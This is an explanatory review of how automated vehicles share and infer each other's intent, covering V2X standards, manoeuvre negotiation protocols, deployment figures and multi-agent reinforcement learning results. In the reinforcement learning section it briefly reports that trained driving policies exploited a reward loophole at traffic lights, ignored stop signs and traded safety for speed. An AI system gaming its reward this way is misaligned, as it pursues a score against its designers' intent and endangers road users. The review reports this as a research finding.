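# Coordinating automated vehicles through shared and inferred intent: methods, failures and safety assurance

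## What it means for automated vehicles to coordinate through intent

Automated vehicles coordinate when each one adjusts its driving to what the others are about to do. The aim is safer and smoother traffic where paths join or cross, such as at highway ramps, lane changes, roundabouts and intersections. This coordination relies on intent, which here means what a vehicle plans to do over the next few seconds. One vehicle can receive another's intent by radio or predict it from how the other vehicle moves. Either way, it acts on a belief that can be wrong, and most of the hard problems in the field concern how much of a vehicle's safety may depend on that belief.

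Suppose a driverless car is coming up an on-ramp at 25 metres per second (90 km/h) while another driverless car travels in the right-hand lane of the highway at 28 metres per second, and the two will reach the end of the ramp at about the same time. The stretch of road where the ramp joins the lane is a conflict zone, which both cars plan to use but must not occupy at the same moment. The ramp car can speed up and enter ahead of the highway car, or slow down and enter behind it. The better choice depends on whether the highway car will hold its speed, brake, accelerate or change lane, and the ramp car has to commit before the highway car does any of these. To coordinate, each car therefore needs a way to know what the other will do.

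### Where another vehicle's plan enters

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that drives a vehicle without a human. It usually works in a cycle that repeats many times a second. Perception turns raw data from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) into a list of objects with positions and speeds. Prediction estimates where those objects will be over the next few seconds. Planning picks a path and speed that avoid their predicted positions, and control converts the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, describes its system in much this way. Its system also uses a detailed map and predicts many possible paths for each nearby road user.

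The ramp car accounts for the highway car's plan in its prediction step. The ramp car is the ego vehicle, the usual term for the vehicle from whose point of view a situation is described. Its sensors measure the highway car's position and speed directly, but not its plan. Without a message, the prediction has to cover everything the highway car might plausibly do, and the planner must either leave room for all of it or risk planning only for the most likely part. A message lets the prediction concentrate on what the highway car has announced. The planner relies on this prediction, so a mistake about the highway car's plan affects the ramp car's own path.

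### The forms intent can take

Mahajan and Zhang (2023), in *Intent-Aware Autonomous Driving*, define an intent as a set of trajectories that the sender commits to staying within. This lets us compare very different kinds of message by the size of their sets. A smaller set is more useful to the receiver but leaves the sender less freedom.

A manoeuvre label is the coarsest form of intent. In Mahajan and Zhang's simulated merge, the highway car chooses among five actions (carry on, change lane left, change lane right, speed up, slow down), and its intent is a row of five ones and zeros marking the actions it may use. The row [1, 1, 0, 0, 0], for example, means the car will carry on and at some point move left. Of the 32 possible rows, the researchers kept four that made sense for a car already in the right-hand lane. The label omits timing, because the simulator picks one of three places at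 random for the car to make its move and the message does not include the place. The ramp car can therefore predict that the lane will clear, but not whether it will clear soon enough.

Sharing bounds on a car's future speed and acceleration narrows the range of positions it could reach. *Conflict Analysis for Cooperative Maneuvering using Vehicle-to-everything (V2X) Communication* (Wang, 2024) gives an example in which the highway car commits to keeping its speed between 25 and 30 metres per second and its acceleration between −2 and +1 metres per second squared. From these bounds, we can calculate that a car now travelling at 28 metres per second will cover between 127 and 148 metres in the next five seconds, a window of 21 metres. Without this message, the ramp car might assume only that the highway car can brake at 8 metres per second squared or accelerate at 2, up to 35 metres per second.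 The highway car could then cover anywhere from 49 to 163 metres, a window more than five times as wide. In one of Wang's simulations with recorded highway traffic, adding intent of this kind changed the ego vehicle's decision from merging behind to merging ahead. The bounds describe only motion along the road, so they leave open whether the car will change lane.

A planned trajectory gives a vehicle's intended position at every moment over the next few seconds. Wang, reviewing earlier work, mentions researchers who encode it as a polynomial in time or as a B-spline, a smooth curve made of joined polynomial pieces. The receiver can compute the gap between the two cars directly. But unless the message also includes a tolerance, the receiver has to guess how closely the sender will follow the trajectory and how soon the sender will replan.

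The remaining forms, learned codes and sentences, are harder to rank from coarse to fine. A learned code is a string of numbers that one neural network produces and another, trained alongside it, can use. Mahajan and Zhang cite one such method, in which each agent generates an imagined trajectory of its own and compresses it into a message. A code can carry anything that proved useful in training, but an engineer cannot easily tell which positions it rules out, and a car from another manufacturer, with a different network, cannot use it at all. Any receiver that can process language, including a human driver, can understand a sentence such as Wang's example, "I will slow down in the next 5 seconds", but the sentence leaves open how hard the car will brake and when within the five seconds it will start.

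### Declared and inferred intent

Declared intent is what a vehicle states in a message, and inferred intent is what another vehicle predicts from the first vehicle's observed behaviour. Mahajan and Zhang note that inference relies on an agent's past actions, while shared intent covers what those actions have not yet revealed. At the merge, the ramp car can infer that the highway car is making room once it begins to slow or drift left. A declaration can arrive before the highway car starts to do either, and the extra time matters on a short ramp. Wang adds that estimates of intent can be inaccurate and may take too long to compute to be useful.

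Inference has the large advantage of working on every road user. In mixed traffic, where automated vehicles share the road with human drivers, cyclists and pedestrians, most road users send no messages, so a car that could handle only declared intent could not drive there.

A car that receives a declaration also still needs a belief about what the sender will do. In Mahajan and Zhang's formulation, the ramp car chooses actions that maximise its expected reward, subject to the constraint that the highway car's trajectory lies inside the set the highway car declared. The constraint holds in their simulation because they wrote the rules that drive the highway car. On a real road, the sender may leave the declared set because it brakes for a child or replans when a third car cuts in. The ramp car therefore depends on its own prediction model when it infers intent, whereas declared intent requires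 an accurate, recent message and a sender that is able and willing to stay within the declared set.

### The four classes of cooperation in SAE J3216

SAE International, the engineering society that publishes the levels of driving automation from 0 to 5, also publishes J3216, a taxonomy of cooperation between vehicles that exchange messages. These vehicles usually communicate through V2X (vehicle-to-everything), which is radio communication between a vehicle and other vehicles, roadside equipment or networks. The taxonomy has four classes, which FAME's *CDA cooperation classes* (2025), part of an EU-funded glossary that quotes the 2021 edition, orders by how much cooperation each entails.

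Class A is status-sharing, which FAME's *Status-sharing cooperation* (2025) describes as "Here I am, and here is what I see." At the merge, the highway car broadcasts its position and speed, and perhaps the speed of the car in front of it. The ramp car gets better data, possibly about a vehicle its own sensors cannot yet detect, but it still has to predict what the highway car will do. This class already has established message formats, the basic safety message and the cooperative awareness message. Wang expects decisions based on status alone to be conservative, because the ego vehicle must allow for many possible futures.

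In Class B, intent-sharing, the sender also shares what it plans to do. The highway car announces that it will slow down or move left, and the ramp car plans around that. FAME's glossary entry *Intent-sharing cooperation* (2025) states that receivers need not act on the information. Its examples include a car that announces a lane change so that the car behind can drop back, and a traffic light that sends out its next change of phase. Turn signals and hand gestures also share intent, but J3216 excludes them because it covers only communication between machines.

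In class C, agreement-seeking, vehicles exchange proposals. The ramp car asks to enter ahead, and the highway car accepts or refuses. According to FAME's *Agreement-seeking cooperation* (2025), a vehicle in this class may propose a plan for others, whereas in class B, intent-sharing, it shares only its own. SAE J3186 and a service from ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, provide message formats for sharing and agreeing manoeuvres.

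Class D is prescriptive ("I will do as directed"). A roadside unit, meaning a fixed computer and radio beside the road, decides that the highway car goes second, and both cars comply. The receiver's willingness does not matter, because the parties have settled beforehand that it will obey. FAME's *Prescriptive cooperation* (2025) names road authorities and fleet operations centres as possible senders. SAE's *Cooperative Driving Automation (CDA) Feature* (2024) describes this merge and gives a procedure for proof-of-concept tests in simulation and on test tracks.

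Wang argues that classes C and D are realistic only between highly automated vehicles, because human drivers cannot reliably negotiate a trajectory or follow a prescribed one. On this view, cooperation in mixed traffic will have to stay within classes A and B.

The taxonomy lets vehicles rely on each other less than the merge example might suggest. Under J3216, class B participants are expected to drive competently whatever the others do. The same applies in class C, where a vehicle may also depart from a plan it has agreed to. The scope of the current edition, SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Cooperative Driving Automation* (2025), states that the document does not imply that automated driving needs cooperation to be safe. On this reading, a declared intent may make the ramp car's merge quicker or smoother, but the ramp car must still cope if the declaration turns out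 to be false. This reading is harder to apply to class D, where the receiving vehicle gives up control over part of its own driving.

### What is in use in 2026

Robotaxi companies now carry passengers in several cities and, judging by their publications, rely on inferred intent. Waymo's account of its driving software covers maps, sensors, prediction and planning but does not mention messages between cars. Waymo, Amazon's Zoox and Tesla appear not to have said publicly that their cars exchange planned manoeuvres, either within a fleet or with another company's vehicles. This is weak evidence that the cars don't, since a company could share plans among its own cars without announcing it.

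The companies do describe other kinds of communication. Waymo (2023) explains that its cars learn from one another through fleet-wide software updates. The same post describes spoken alerts, some of which declare the car's intent to people by warning pedestrians that they are standing in its intended path. When a car meets a confusing scene, such as an odd arrangement of cones, it can send questions to human staff and receive answers (Waymo, 2024). Zoox's vehicles carry three cellular modems, which Popov says support remote monitoring and teleoperation. Xataka On's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Started Honking at Each Other at 4 a.m* reports that Waymo's cars repeatedly sounded an automatic horn, meant to prevent low-speed collisions, at other Waymo cars, which hints that they were not sharing plans with each other, at least while parking.

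Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, comes closest to an explicit position on communication between automated vehicles. Not Tesla App's *Teslas to report real-time data to help with road closures* quotes him as seeing some merit in communication between Teslas but saying it "won't be needed for Full Self-Driving at all", referring to Tesla's driving software. His reason is that humans will drive most cars for a long time, which limits the value of a link that only Teslas can use. This is a fair point about the average road, but it is weaker in a place like Austin, Texas, where Waymo, Zoox and Tesla all run driverless services and their cars meet. After a standoff there in October 2026 between one car from each company, 凤凰网's *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026) stated that cars of different brands cannot communicate at all, though the article quotes no operator.

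V2X radio is spreading separately from the robotaxis, and the clearest figures come from China. Carmakers there use C-V2X, a version based on cellular technology that also lets vehicles communicate directly. The business reporter 范 (2026) writes in *未来车辆将被强制安装C-V2X？* that 344,000 new passenger cars had factory-fitted C-V2X in the first half of 2026, or 4.03% of the market, and that there were more than 11,000 roadside units by the start of the year. At that rate, the chance that two new cars meeting at random both have the radio is about one in 600.

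Mandates may change this. A draft Chinese standard would require the radio in new commercial buses, trucks and tractor units starting 25 months after the standard takes effect, and an unnamed industry source told 范 that work on a wider mandate had begun. India plans to require C-V2X in all new motor vehicles, including two-wheelers, from October 2028. The United States has a national deployment plan, Europe now accepts either of the two competing radio technologies, and Japan is still working on standards.

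The services are mostly warnings. China's 2027 new-car assessment programme will test C-V2X in six situations, among them a fast approach to a car ahead, a crossing vehicle hidden from view, and a crashed car on the road. These are class A functions, apart from a traffic-light alert that would count as class B if the light sends its planned phase change. None of the six seems to require a car to announce its next manoeuvre. Li Keqiang, a Tsinghua University engineer who advises the national programme, expects services that combine vehicle, roadside and cloud data to reach production cars through apps and dashboard screens this year, and to connect with the driving system in 2027. Messages in which a car shares its own intent remain largely at the research stage. Wang built some with commercially available radios and tested them at the University of Michigan's Mcity test track and on public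 highways.

### Four terms from safety engineering

A company that puts a driverless car on the road has to justify relying on the car's predictions, usually with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Zoox released the framework for its safety case in 2026. Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026) describes the framework as an account of how engineers identify hazards, test for failures, measure risk and decide whether a change can go out to the fleet. One criterion is that the robotaxi must do at least as well as a nominal human driver in simulations of rare collision scenarios (Zoox, 2026).

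The "stated use" matters because a safety case holds only within an operational design domain, the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which a system is intended to work. An early application from Waymo, for example, confined its driverless cars to a defined area where it had already tested them extensively. The domain can also shrink, as it did in November 2026 when Waymo halted all freeway rides, and therefore the kind of merge described above, after incidents in construction zones (EVwire, 2026).

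Functional safety, the subject of ISO 26262, is safety against faults in electronics and software, such as a sensor that dies or a brake controller that crashes. Zoox applies that standard to its sensors, computers, actuator controllers and firmware. Safety of the intended functionality, the subject of ISO 21448, is safety against a system that works as built but is not good enough for the situation. Mistaken beliefs about intent mostly fall into this second category. For example, Zoox recalled its driving software in 2025 after a collision in Las Vegas. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) gives the cause as an "inaccurately confident prediction of the other vehicle's behavior" at speeds above 40 mph, and describes no broken part.

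## Standard messages for sharing and agreeing manoeuvres

A car can predict another car's behaviour with high confidence and still be wrong, as happened with a Zoox car in Las Vegas. A message from the other car could correct the prediction, but only if cars from different manufacturers use the same format and handle requests, acceptances and refusals in the same way. SAE has published a standard for this, and ETSI is working on one.

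### What the messages contain

SAE International's *Application Protocol and Requirements for Maneuver Sharing and Coordinating Service* (2023), usually known as J3186, defines messages that go beyond the basic safety message, which carries only a vehicle's status. It covers communication between vehicles but not with roadside units. According to a comparison by ETSI (2024), a J3186 message describes a manoeuvre as one or more steps. For each step, it lists the vehicle that will carry it out, the vehicles it affects, the timing and motion, and the road space needed. The sender can describe that space as a box at a fixed position, a box next to one or two other vehicles, or a trajectory. In the merge example, the ramp car would probably ask for the moving gap in front of the highway car.

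ETSI's equivalent is the Manoeuvre Coordination Service, which it has so far described in a pre-standardization study. The study proposes a message that always contains the sender's planned trajectory (which ETSI calls "reference"). The sender can add a desired trajectory ("requested"), which it would prefer but cannot drive because a vehicle with priority is in the way. It can also add an alternative trajectory, as an offer to help another vehicle. The ramp car's planned trajectory might be to slow down and enter behind the highway car, while its desired trajectory is to enter ahead. The highway car can offer to slow a little by sending that slower trajectory as its alternative.

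ETSI's rules require planned trajectories to be free of conflicts. The ramp car should therefore always have a plan that works without anyone's help, so a refused or lost request only delays it.

Each trajectory also has a cost between −1 and 1. The value −1 stands for the best trajectory the sender could drive if every other vehicle gave way, and 1 for the greatest effort it would make to help someone else. Each manufacturer calculates costs with its own formula, so a 0.4 from one make of car may represent less inconvenience than a 0.3 from another, and ETSI expects the numbers to show only a trend. The proposed format doesn't seem to stop a manufacturer from tuning its cars to exaggerate their needs. One attraction of negotiating in natural language is that the sender could explain why it wants help, which it can't do with a number.

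The trajectories reach about 30 seconds ahead, and ETSI suggests describing them relative to the lanes, with one polynomial for the car's distance along the lane over time and another for its sideways offset. This makes a lane change explicit in the message, but the receiver has to match the sender's lanes to its own map. If the sender misjudges its position by a few metres, its message can put it in the wrong lane. The message can also include whether the car's speed and steering are under automatic control, which helps the receiver judge how closely the sender will follow its plan.

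### Who may ask whom for what

In ETSI's scheme, the car without right of way must resolve any conflict itself, for example by slowing down, but it may send a desired trajectory to ask the other car to make room. The car with right of way may then change its plan if the drawbacks are acceptable. In the basic version, it accepts by broadcasting a new planned trajectory that makes room. An extended version adds explicit acceptances and refusals. The car with right of way can also offer to make room without being asked.

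If a conflict persists, it means the two cars understand the situation differently. Both then have to adopt a fallback, typically slowing down, regardless of priority. In ETSI's example, a car entering a highway accepts a time to collision of under one second, while the car already on the highway requires more.

Roadside units and traffic centres can propose manoeuvres to several vehicles at once. All the vehicles involved must accept a roadside proposal before they start, and if one refuses, the roadside unit may propose something else. Police cars, rescue vehicles and road operators can send prescriptive requests if they have special permission. ETSI still wants the receiving vehicle to be able to check and reject these requests, whereas SAE's class D requires the receiver to obey. This difference could cause trouble if a control centre expects a car to obey but its designers have allowed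 it to refuse.

### What ETSI has published so far

ETSI's specification for manoeuvre coordination, TS 103 561, was at draft version 0.0.9 in January 2025, and ETSI does not appear to have published a final version since.

A simpler form of intent sharing has progressed further. ETSI's *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Facilities Layer; Cooperative Awareness Service; Release 2* (2025) specifies the cooperative awareness message, in which cars broadcast their position and speed and can now include an optional predicted path. It recommends including the path every 950 milliseconds, although a car may do so sooner if its last prediction has become seriously wrong. Position updates are much more frequent. If the channel has room, a car must send a new message whenever it has moved more than 4 metres, so a car travelling at 28 metres per second sends at least five a second.

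A path in these messages may also lack timing, because ETSI's data type for a predicted path makes the travel time between its points (up to 16) optional. Without those times, the ramp car could determine which lane the highway car will use but not when it will reach the conflict zone.

### One lane change, step by step

Engineers can implement J3186 in different ways. In *Towards effective V2X maneuver coordinations*, Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues built a version as a state machine, in which a car is always in one of a few defined states and particular events move it to another. Suppose a car approaching a slow truck is trying to move left, but another car in the left lane is in the way. In J3186, the car trying to move is the host vehicle and the car in its way is the remote vehicle.

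1. In the awareness state, both cars broadcast their planned trajectories for the next five seconds. The host starts a negotiation only if changing lanes would benefit it within that time and the remote's plan blocks it. The lane change must also be safe if the remote brakes at 2 metres per second squared for one second and then holds its speed. That braking would leave the remote 9 metres further back after five seconds than if it had kept going.
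2. In the negotiation state, the host sends a request every 100 milliseconds for up to one second. The request includes the time the host expects to finish, so that both cars can run the same timers. If the remote refuses, it stays in the awareness state and promptly sends another ordinary intent message. If it accepts, it sends a response every 100 milliseconds until it receives a confirmation from the host.
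3. In the execution state, the host keeps sending confirmations while it waits for the gap and changes lane. The remote starts braking once it has received one. The host gives up if it has not finished within three seconds of its original estimate. Because it plans at most five seconds ahead, the whole exchange can last up to eight seconds.
4. The host then goes back to sending intent messages. When the remote receives one, it treats the manoeuvre as over.

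The group tested this in a highway simulation, where the success rate fell from 62% of attempts at 10 vehicles per kilometre per lane to 27% at 25. At the higher density, 25% of attempts failed during negotiation, almost always because the remote was already busy with another lane change. The host could ask again straight away, which raised this figure. The other 48% failed during execution, mostly because other cars braked or changed lane in ways the host had not anticipated, so it ran out of time.

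### How much shared intent helps

Better knowledge of other cars' plans should reduce these execution failures. In *Importance of Intent-Sharing for V2X-based Maneuver Coordination*, the same group, Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues (2025), tested this by simulating a 5-kilometre highway with three lanes in each direction and traffic made up of 80% cars and 20% trucks. In the baseline runs, the host assumed that the vehicles around it would keep their current speed. In the intent-sharing runs, it had trajectories for the vehicles immediately behind it and for all vehicles up to 500 metres ahead. The researchers allowed no new coordination within 500 metres of one already under way, which nearly eliminated failed negotiations.

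| Vehicles per km per lane | Prediction | Successes per vehicle per hour | Failures per vehicle per hour | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Constant speed | 4.1 | 3.1 | 57.3% |
| 15 | Shared intent | 4.4 | 0.7 | 85.2% |
| 25 | Constant speed | 5.1 | 5.2 | 41.0% |
| 25 | Shared intent | 6.2 | 1.6 | 79.1% |

Most of the improvement came from avoiding attempts that were going to fail. At the lower density, successful lane changes rose by only 7%, while failures, in which the host ran out of time or did something else instead, fell by 77%. Fewer failures are still useful, because in a failed attempt the remote car may slow down for nothing and the cars behind it may have to slow down too. The researchers do not report collisions, so the results concern efficiency more than safety.

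The baseline figure of 41.0% does not match the counts beside it, which give about 50%, so one of them must be wrong. In the group's earlier simulation, about 36% of the lane changes that got through negotiation at this density succeeded, which makes 41.0% slightly more plausible, although the set-ups differed. The gain is large either way. With a stationary vehicle blocking the right-hand lane, the success rate rose from 55.3% to 84.6% at the lower density and from 47.3% to 78.9% at the higher one.

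The bigger problem is that the shared intent was close to perfect. The researchers computed the other vehicles' trajectories with the same mobility models that moved those vehicles in the simulation, instead of using plans the vehicles had made and broadcast. The host could therefore foresee lane changes and braking that were still to come. A real car replans many times a second, and its current plan cannot include its reaction to something that has not happened yet. In the earlier simulation, the cars did broadcast planned trajectories, and nearly half of the attempts still failed during execution at a density of 25 vehicles per kilometre per lane. This suggests that the benefit depends much more on how accurate the plans are than on sharing them.

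The comparison favours shared intent in two other ways. Assuming constant speed is a crude way to predict motion (assuming constant acceleration gave similar results), and a modern learned predictor would probably narrow the gap. The host also had a trajectory for every vehicle in the area it considered. If only 4% of cars had the radio, as with new cars in China in early 2026, the host would have to predict the motion of almost all of them.

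Even with such good information, a fifth of attempts failed at the higher density. Molina-Masegosa and colleagues attribute this mainly to the 500-metre limit. The host assumed that vehicles near the edge of that range would keep a constant speed, and it ignored vehicles beyond it. When a car 600 metres ahead brakes, the cars behind it brake in turn, and the braking can spread to the vehicles around the host before the lane change is complete. They also tried limits between 400 and 600 metres and report similar trends without giving figures, so it is hard to say how much a longer range would help.

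### Lost messages and crowded channels

Radio losses hardly mattered in these simulations. In the earlier study by Molina-Masegosa and colleagues, lost messages caused fewer than 0.1% of attempts to fail at every density. A large part of the reason is that the cars repeat their messages. A one-second negotiation has room for about ten messages in sequence, and only a request, a response and a confirmation have to get through. If the radio lost half of all messages at random, the negotiation would still succeed about 19 times in 20. But real losses often come in runs. If a truck between the two cars blocks the signal for two seconds, repeating a message for one second does not help.

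Repetition also takes up time on the radio channel, which all nearby vehicles share. At 25 vehicles per kilometre per lane, a six-lane highway has 150 vehicles within 500 metres of any car. If each of them broadcast its planned trajectory ten times a second in a 330-byte message, over a radio that sends 6 megabits per second, the messages would fill about two thirds of the available time, before counting overhead or other kinds of message. At one message a second they would fill about 7%.

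Engineers therefore need rules for when a car should send a message. In the group's simulations, a car sends an intent message when its planned trajectory has changed significantly or when a second has passed since the last message, but at most once every 100 milliseconds. A threshold of 1.5 metres for a significant change would catch every lane change, since lanes are usually about 3.5 metres wide. Requests, responses and confirmations go out at the full rate. The weakness of this rule is that if the ramp car has received nothing from the highway car for half a second, it cannot tell whether the highway car's plan is unchanged or an update was lost.

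Congestion control can make this worse. When the channel is busy, the ETSI rules for awareness messages allow the minimum gap between a car's messages to grow from 100 milliseconds to one second. If a similar limit applied to requests, a one-second negotiation would allow only one or two attempts, so repetition would give little or no protection when the road is busiest.

Delay also matters, because a car at 100 kilometres an hour covers almost 3 metres in 100 milliseconds. ETSI estimates that radio transmission between nearby cars takes only a few milliseconds. Sensing, planning and security checks at both ends add more, and the study leaves limits on the total delay for later work.

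### What an agreement does not promise

When the highway car accepts a request, its planner has found the request acceptable by its manufacturer's own standards, but this does not prove that the manoeuvre is safe. ETSI leaves the minimum time to collision to each vehicle, so the cars have no common definition of a conflict. The agreement also does not bind anyone else on the road, so a human driver can move into the gap that the highway car has opened. ETSI therefore has the car that asked for the gap confirm with its own sensors that the gap exists before it moves. Conflict analysis tries to answer the separate question of whether the manoeuvre would still be safe if the other car broke the agreement.

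A partner may also abort without the other car detecting it at once. Suppose the remote has accepted a request but receives no confirmation within the one-second limit. It drops the manoeuvre before it starts to brake. The host has already received the acceptance, so it stays in the execution state and waits for a gap that the remote will not open. The host is informed of the change only by the remote's next intent message, which may arrive up to a second later, or longer if that message is lost. Until then, the host's own sensors are its only protection against acting on the cancelled agreement. This situation did not occur in the simulations of Molina-Masegosa and colleagues, but only because confirmations nearly always got through.

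Under privacy rules, cars with V2X change their radio identity from time to time. If the highway car does so during a merge, the ramp car may lose track of which vehicle made the agreement. ETSI suggests letting vehicles keep the same identity for a set period while they coordinate.

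## Vehicles trained together to share their intent

With the SAE and ETSI formats, engineers decide in advance what a message means and how a car should respond to it. Multi-agent reinforcement learning instead trains several simulated cars at once, with rewards that depend on what they do together, so that they learn by trial and error how to use each other's messages. This can produce cooperative behavior that no engineer specified. But training only increases a score, so it doesn't guarantee safety, as Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee note in *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026). The evidence also comes from a narrow set of situations. The survey *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026) lists mainly intersections without signals, lane changes, merging and platooning.

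### Learning while the others learn

Cars train in a simulator, in short episodes of traffic. At each step, each car receives an observation, such as its distance to the vehicles around it. The observation is partial because a truck may hide another car and no sensor can measure another car's plan. The car's policy, usually a neural network, turns the observation and any messages from other cars into a probability for each available action, such as speeding up or changing lane. The simulator then moves all the cars and gives a reward, which might include points for speed and a penalty for a crash. Over many episodes, the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make actions that led to a high total reward more likely.

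Vehicles trained to cooperate usually share a reward. Han, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Shared Information-Based Safe And Efficient Behavior Planning For Connected Autonomous Vehicles*, give every connected car the same score, based on average speed and comfort. A highway car can then raise its own score by slowing down for a merging car, if the two do better together. But a shared score does not show how much each car contributed, and cars learn whatever behavior raises the score, whether or not the designers intended it. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, found that their policies exploited a loophole in the reward at traffic lights and had no incentive to stop at stop signs.

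A harder problem is that every car's surroundings include other cars that are also learning. Suppose the highway car often yields early in training, so the ramp car learns to enter ahead. Meanwhile, the highway car learns that it earns more by holding its speed. The ramp car's lesson is now wrong, although the road and the physics are the same. We can write the world as car *i* experiences it like this:

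$$P_i(s' \mid s, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} P(s' \mid s, a_i, a_{-i})\;\pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s)$$

The left side is the probability that traffic moves from state *s* to state *s'* when car *i* takes action *a<sub>i</sub>*. The right side adds up this probability over every combination of actions the other cars might take, weighted by how likely each combination is under their policies π<sub>−i</sub>. Every training update changes π<sub>−i</sub> and therefore the left side, a problem called non-stationarity. If the cars share information about their policies, each one can at least observe what is changing.

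### How IntNet shares intent

In *IntNet* (Parada, Yu and Angeloudis, 2026), each car sends the others a description of its policy a moment ago and the policy it expects to follow over the next few steps. *MAPPO-PIS* (2024) had already used shared intentions in this kind of training, but IntNet shows clearly what a learned intent message contains.

The cars exchange messages twice in every step. In the first exchange, each car sends an encoded observation, a list of numbers that its network computes from 64 distance measurements around the car. It also sends a "policy fingerprint", the probabilities it gave to each of the five possible manoeuvres one step earlier.

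Each car then forecasts its own behaviour. A separate network, *f*<sub>obs</sub>, predicts what the car will observe next, based on its current observation and the other cars' fingerprints. The car's policy computes the probabilities it would choose if it saw that. To look further ahead, the car feeds each predicted observation back into *f*<sub>obs</sub>, up to a horizon of *H* steps:

$$\hat{o}_i(t+h) = f_{\text{obs}}\big(\hat{o}_i(t+h-1),\ p_{-i}(t+h-1)\big) \qquad p_i(t+h) = \big[\,\pi\big(a \mid \hat{o}_i(t+h),\ m_{-i}(t+h)\big)\,\big]_{a \in A}$$

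Here ô is a predicted observation, *p* a fingerprint, π the policy, *m* the messages from the other cars and *A* the set of actions. The equation on the left applies from the second step ahead, because the first step starts from the real observation. In the second exchange, the car sends its *H* projected fingerprints as its intent, which is ten numbers when *H* = 2.

A receiving car uses attention to weigh these messages. It computes a score for each sender from the sender's encoded features and its own, using a function learned in training. It then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1 and takes the weighted sum of the messages. A scheduler also selects which cars exchange messages at each step. In an intersection test, the scheduler used 41% of the possible links, and the success rate was 88.2%, about the same as the 86.3% with all links.

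A forecast for two steps ahead needs messages that the other cars have not yet sent, and Parada and colleagues do not explain what their equations use in place of those messages.

### What the tests found

The tests ran in a modified version of highway-env, the simulator Mahajan and Zhang used for their merging scenario. Cars could detect others within 80 metres and exchange messages within 60. The highway scene had four automated and four human-driven cars, and the merging scene had three automated and two human-driven. According to the paper's text, the intersection had only automated cars, but the parameter list includes two human-driven ones. The simulated human drivers followed simple formulas for keeping a gap and changing lanes.

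The researchers compared IntNet with one baseline that used no communication and three (CommNet, IC3Net and MAGIC) that share encoded observations but not future plans. They trained each method with three random seeds and tested it over 100 episodes. The table gives the percentage of test episodes in which every automated car reached its destination.

| Method | Highway | Intersection | Merging |
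|---|---|---|---|
| No communication | 62.6 ± 3.6 | 65.3 ± 8.4 | 10.3 ± 6.4 |
| IC3Net | 59.5 ± 6.1 | 70.7 ± 6.3 | 10.5 ± 8.3 |
| CommNet | 64.1 ± 8.4 | 41.0 ± 8.2 | 26.3 ± 7.6 |
| MAGIC | 77.6 ± 8.1 | 75.4 ± 6.7 | 66.1 ± 10.1 |
| IntNet | 97.1 ± 2.6 | 89.7 ± 5.9 | 93.2 ± 9.9 |

Communication alone did not reliably help. Cars using CommNet did much worse at the intersection than cars that did not communicate. IntNet beat MAGIC by 14 to 27 percentage points. MAGIC is the fairest comparison because it also learns which cars should exchange messages and weighs those messages by attention. Shared intent is the most likely reason for the gap, but the researchers did not test IntNet with only the forecasts removed, so the fingerprints or other design choices may explain some of it.

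The reward may also partly explain the very low merging scores. At the intersection, the penalty for a collision had five times the weight of the reward for arriving, but in the merging scene the two had equal weight, so the penalty for crashing was relatively small. Parada and colleagues report that the baselines there often learned to go faster at the expense of safety.

In the intersection scene, the share of IntNet episodes with at least one collision rose from 0% with two cars to 1.1% with four, 1.7% with six, 3.5% with eight and 5.2% with ten. IC3Net reached 15.4% with ten. Going from six cars to ten triples the number of pairs that could collide, from 15 to 45, and IntNet's collision rate also roughly tripled. That would fit a roughly constant risk per pair, but the spread is about as large as the rates themselves, and 100 episodes are too few to reliably tell a rate of zero from one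 of 1%. Most failures at the intersection were probably cars running out of time rather than crashing. With four cars, about 10% of episodes ended without every car arriving, but only about 1% included a collision.

Parada and colleagues also tested horizons of one to six steps, but only in the merging scene. The success rate fell and varied more beyond *H* = 2, so they used two steps in every scene. If they kept the simulator's default of one decision per second, an IntNet car shares its intent for the next two seconds, compared with the five-second trajectories in the lane-change simulations of Molina-Masegosa and colleagues.

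The training of *f*<sub>obs</sub> probably explains some of this. It penalises the squared difference between the predicted and actual next observation, which favours an average of the possible futures. Suppose a car ahead is equally likely to stay in its lane or leave it. The sensor would measure 20 metres if the car stayed and 80 if it left. The best prediction under this penalty is 50 metres, where there will be no car. The other cars' fingerprints can show which will happen, but each further step builds on the previous prediction and on fingerprints that are themselves forecasts.

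### A forecast is not a commitment

An IntNet intent is a prediction, made by the sender's own model, of what the sender will do. The sender is not bound by it, unlike the highway car in Mahajan and Zhang's merge. IntNet's reward covers speed, collisions, arrival and merging, but not whether a car followed its prediction, so a sender that departs from its prediction loses reward only if this causes a crash or a delay. A neural policy also normally gives every action at least a small probability, so the message does not strictly rule out any trajectory.

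The forecasts also depend on each other. If the ramp car and the highway car both forecast that they will probably go first, each receives the other's forecast and slows down, which makes both forecasts wrong. At the next step both forecast slowing, and both may speed up. Training the cars together should teach them to settle which goes first, but they learn a convention specific to those networks. Mahajan and Zhang avoided this loop by controlling the highway car with fixed rules, so only the ramp car had to learn.

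A message can instead be a request that a fixed rule grants or refuses. In *SIGN-MAPPO*, Fan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) simulated an intersection without signals where half of the 90 vehicles had human drivers. The first automated car in each lane sends either "Stop" or "Go". Each car that wants to go then ranks the "Go" requests it has received by waiting time, queue length and distance to the stop line. It gives way if its path conflicts with that of a higher-ranked car, or of a human-driven car that seems about to enter. Unlike in IntNet, training penalises a car when the rule overturns its "Go". The rule still changed 20–25% of the cars' intentions at the end of training, so a "Go" message does not guarantee that the car will go.

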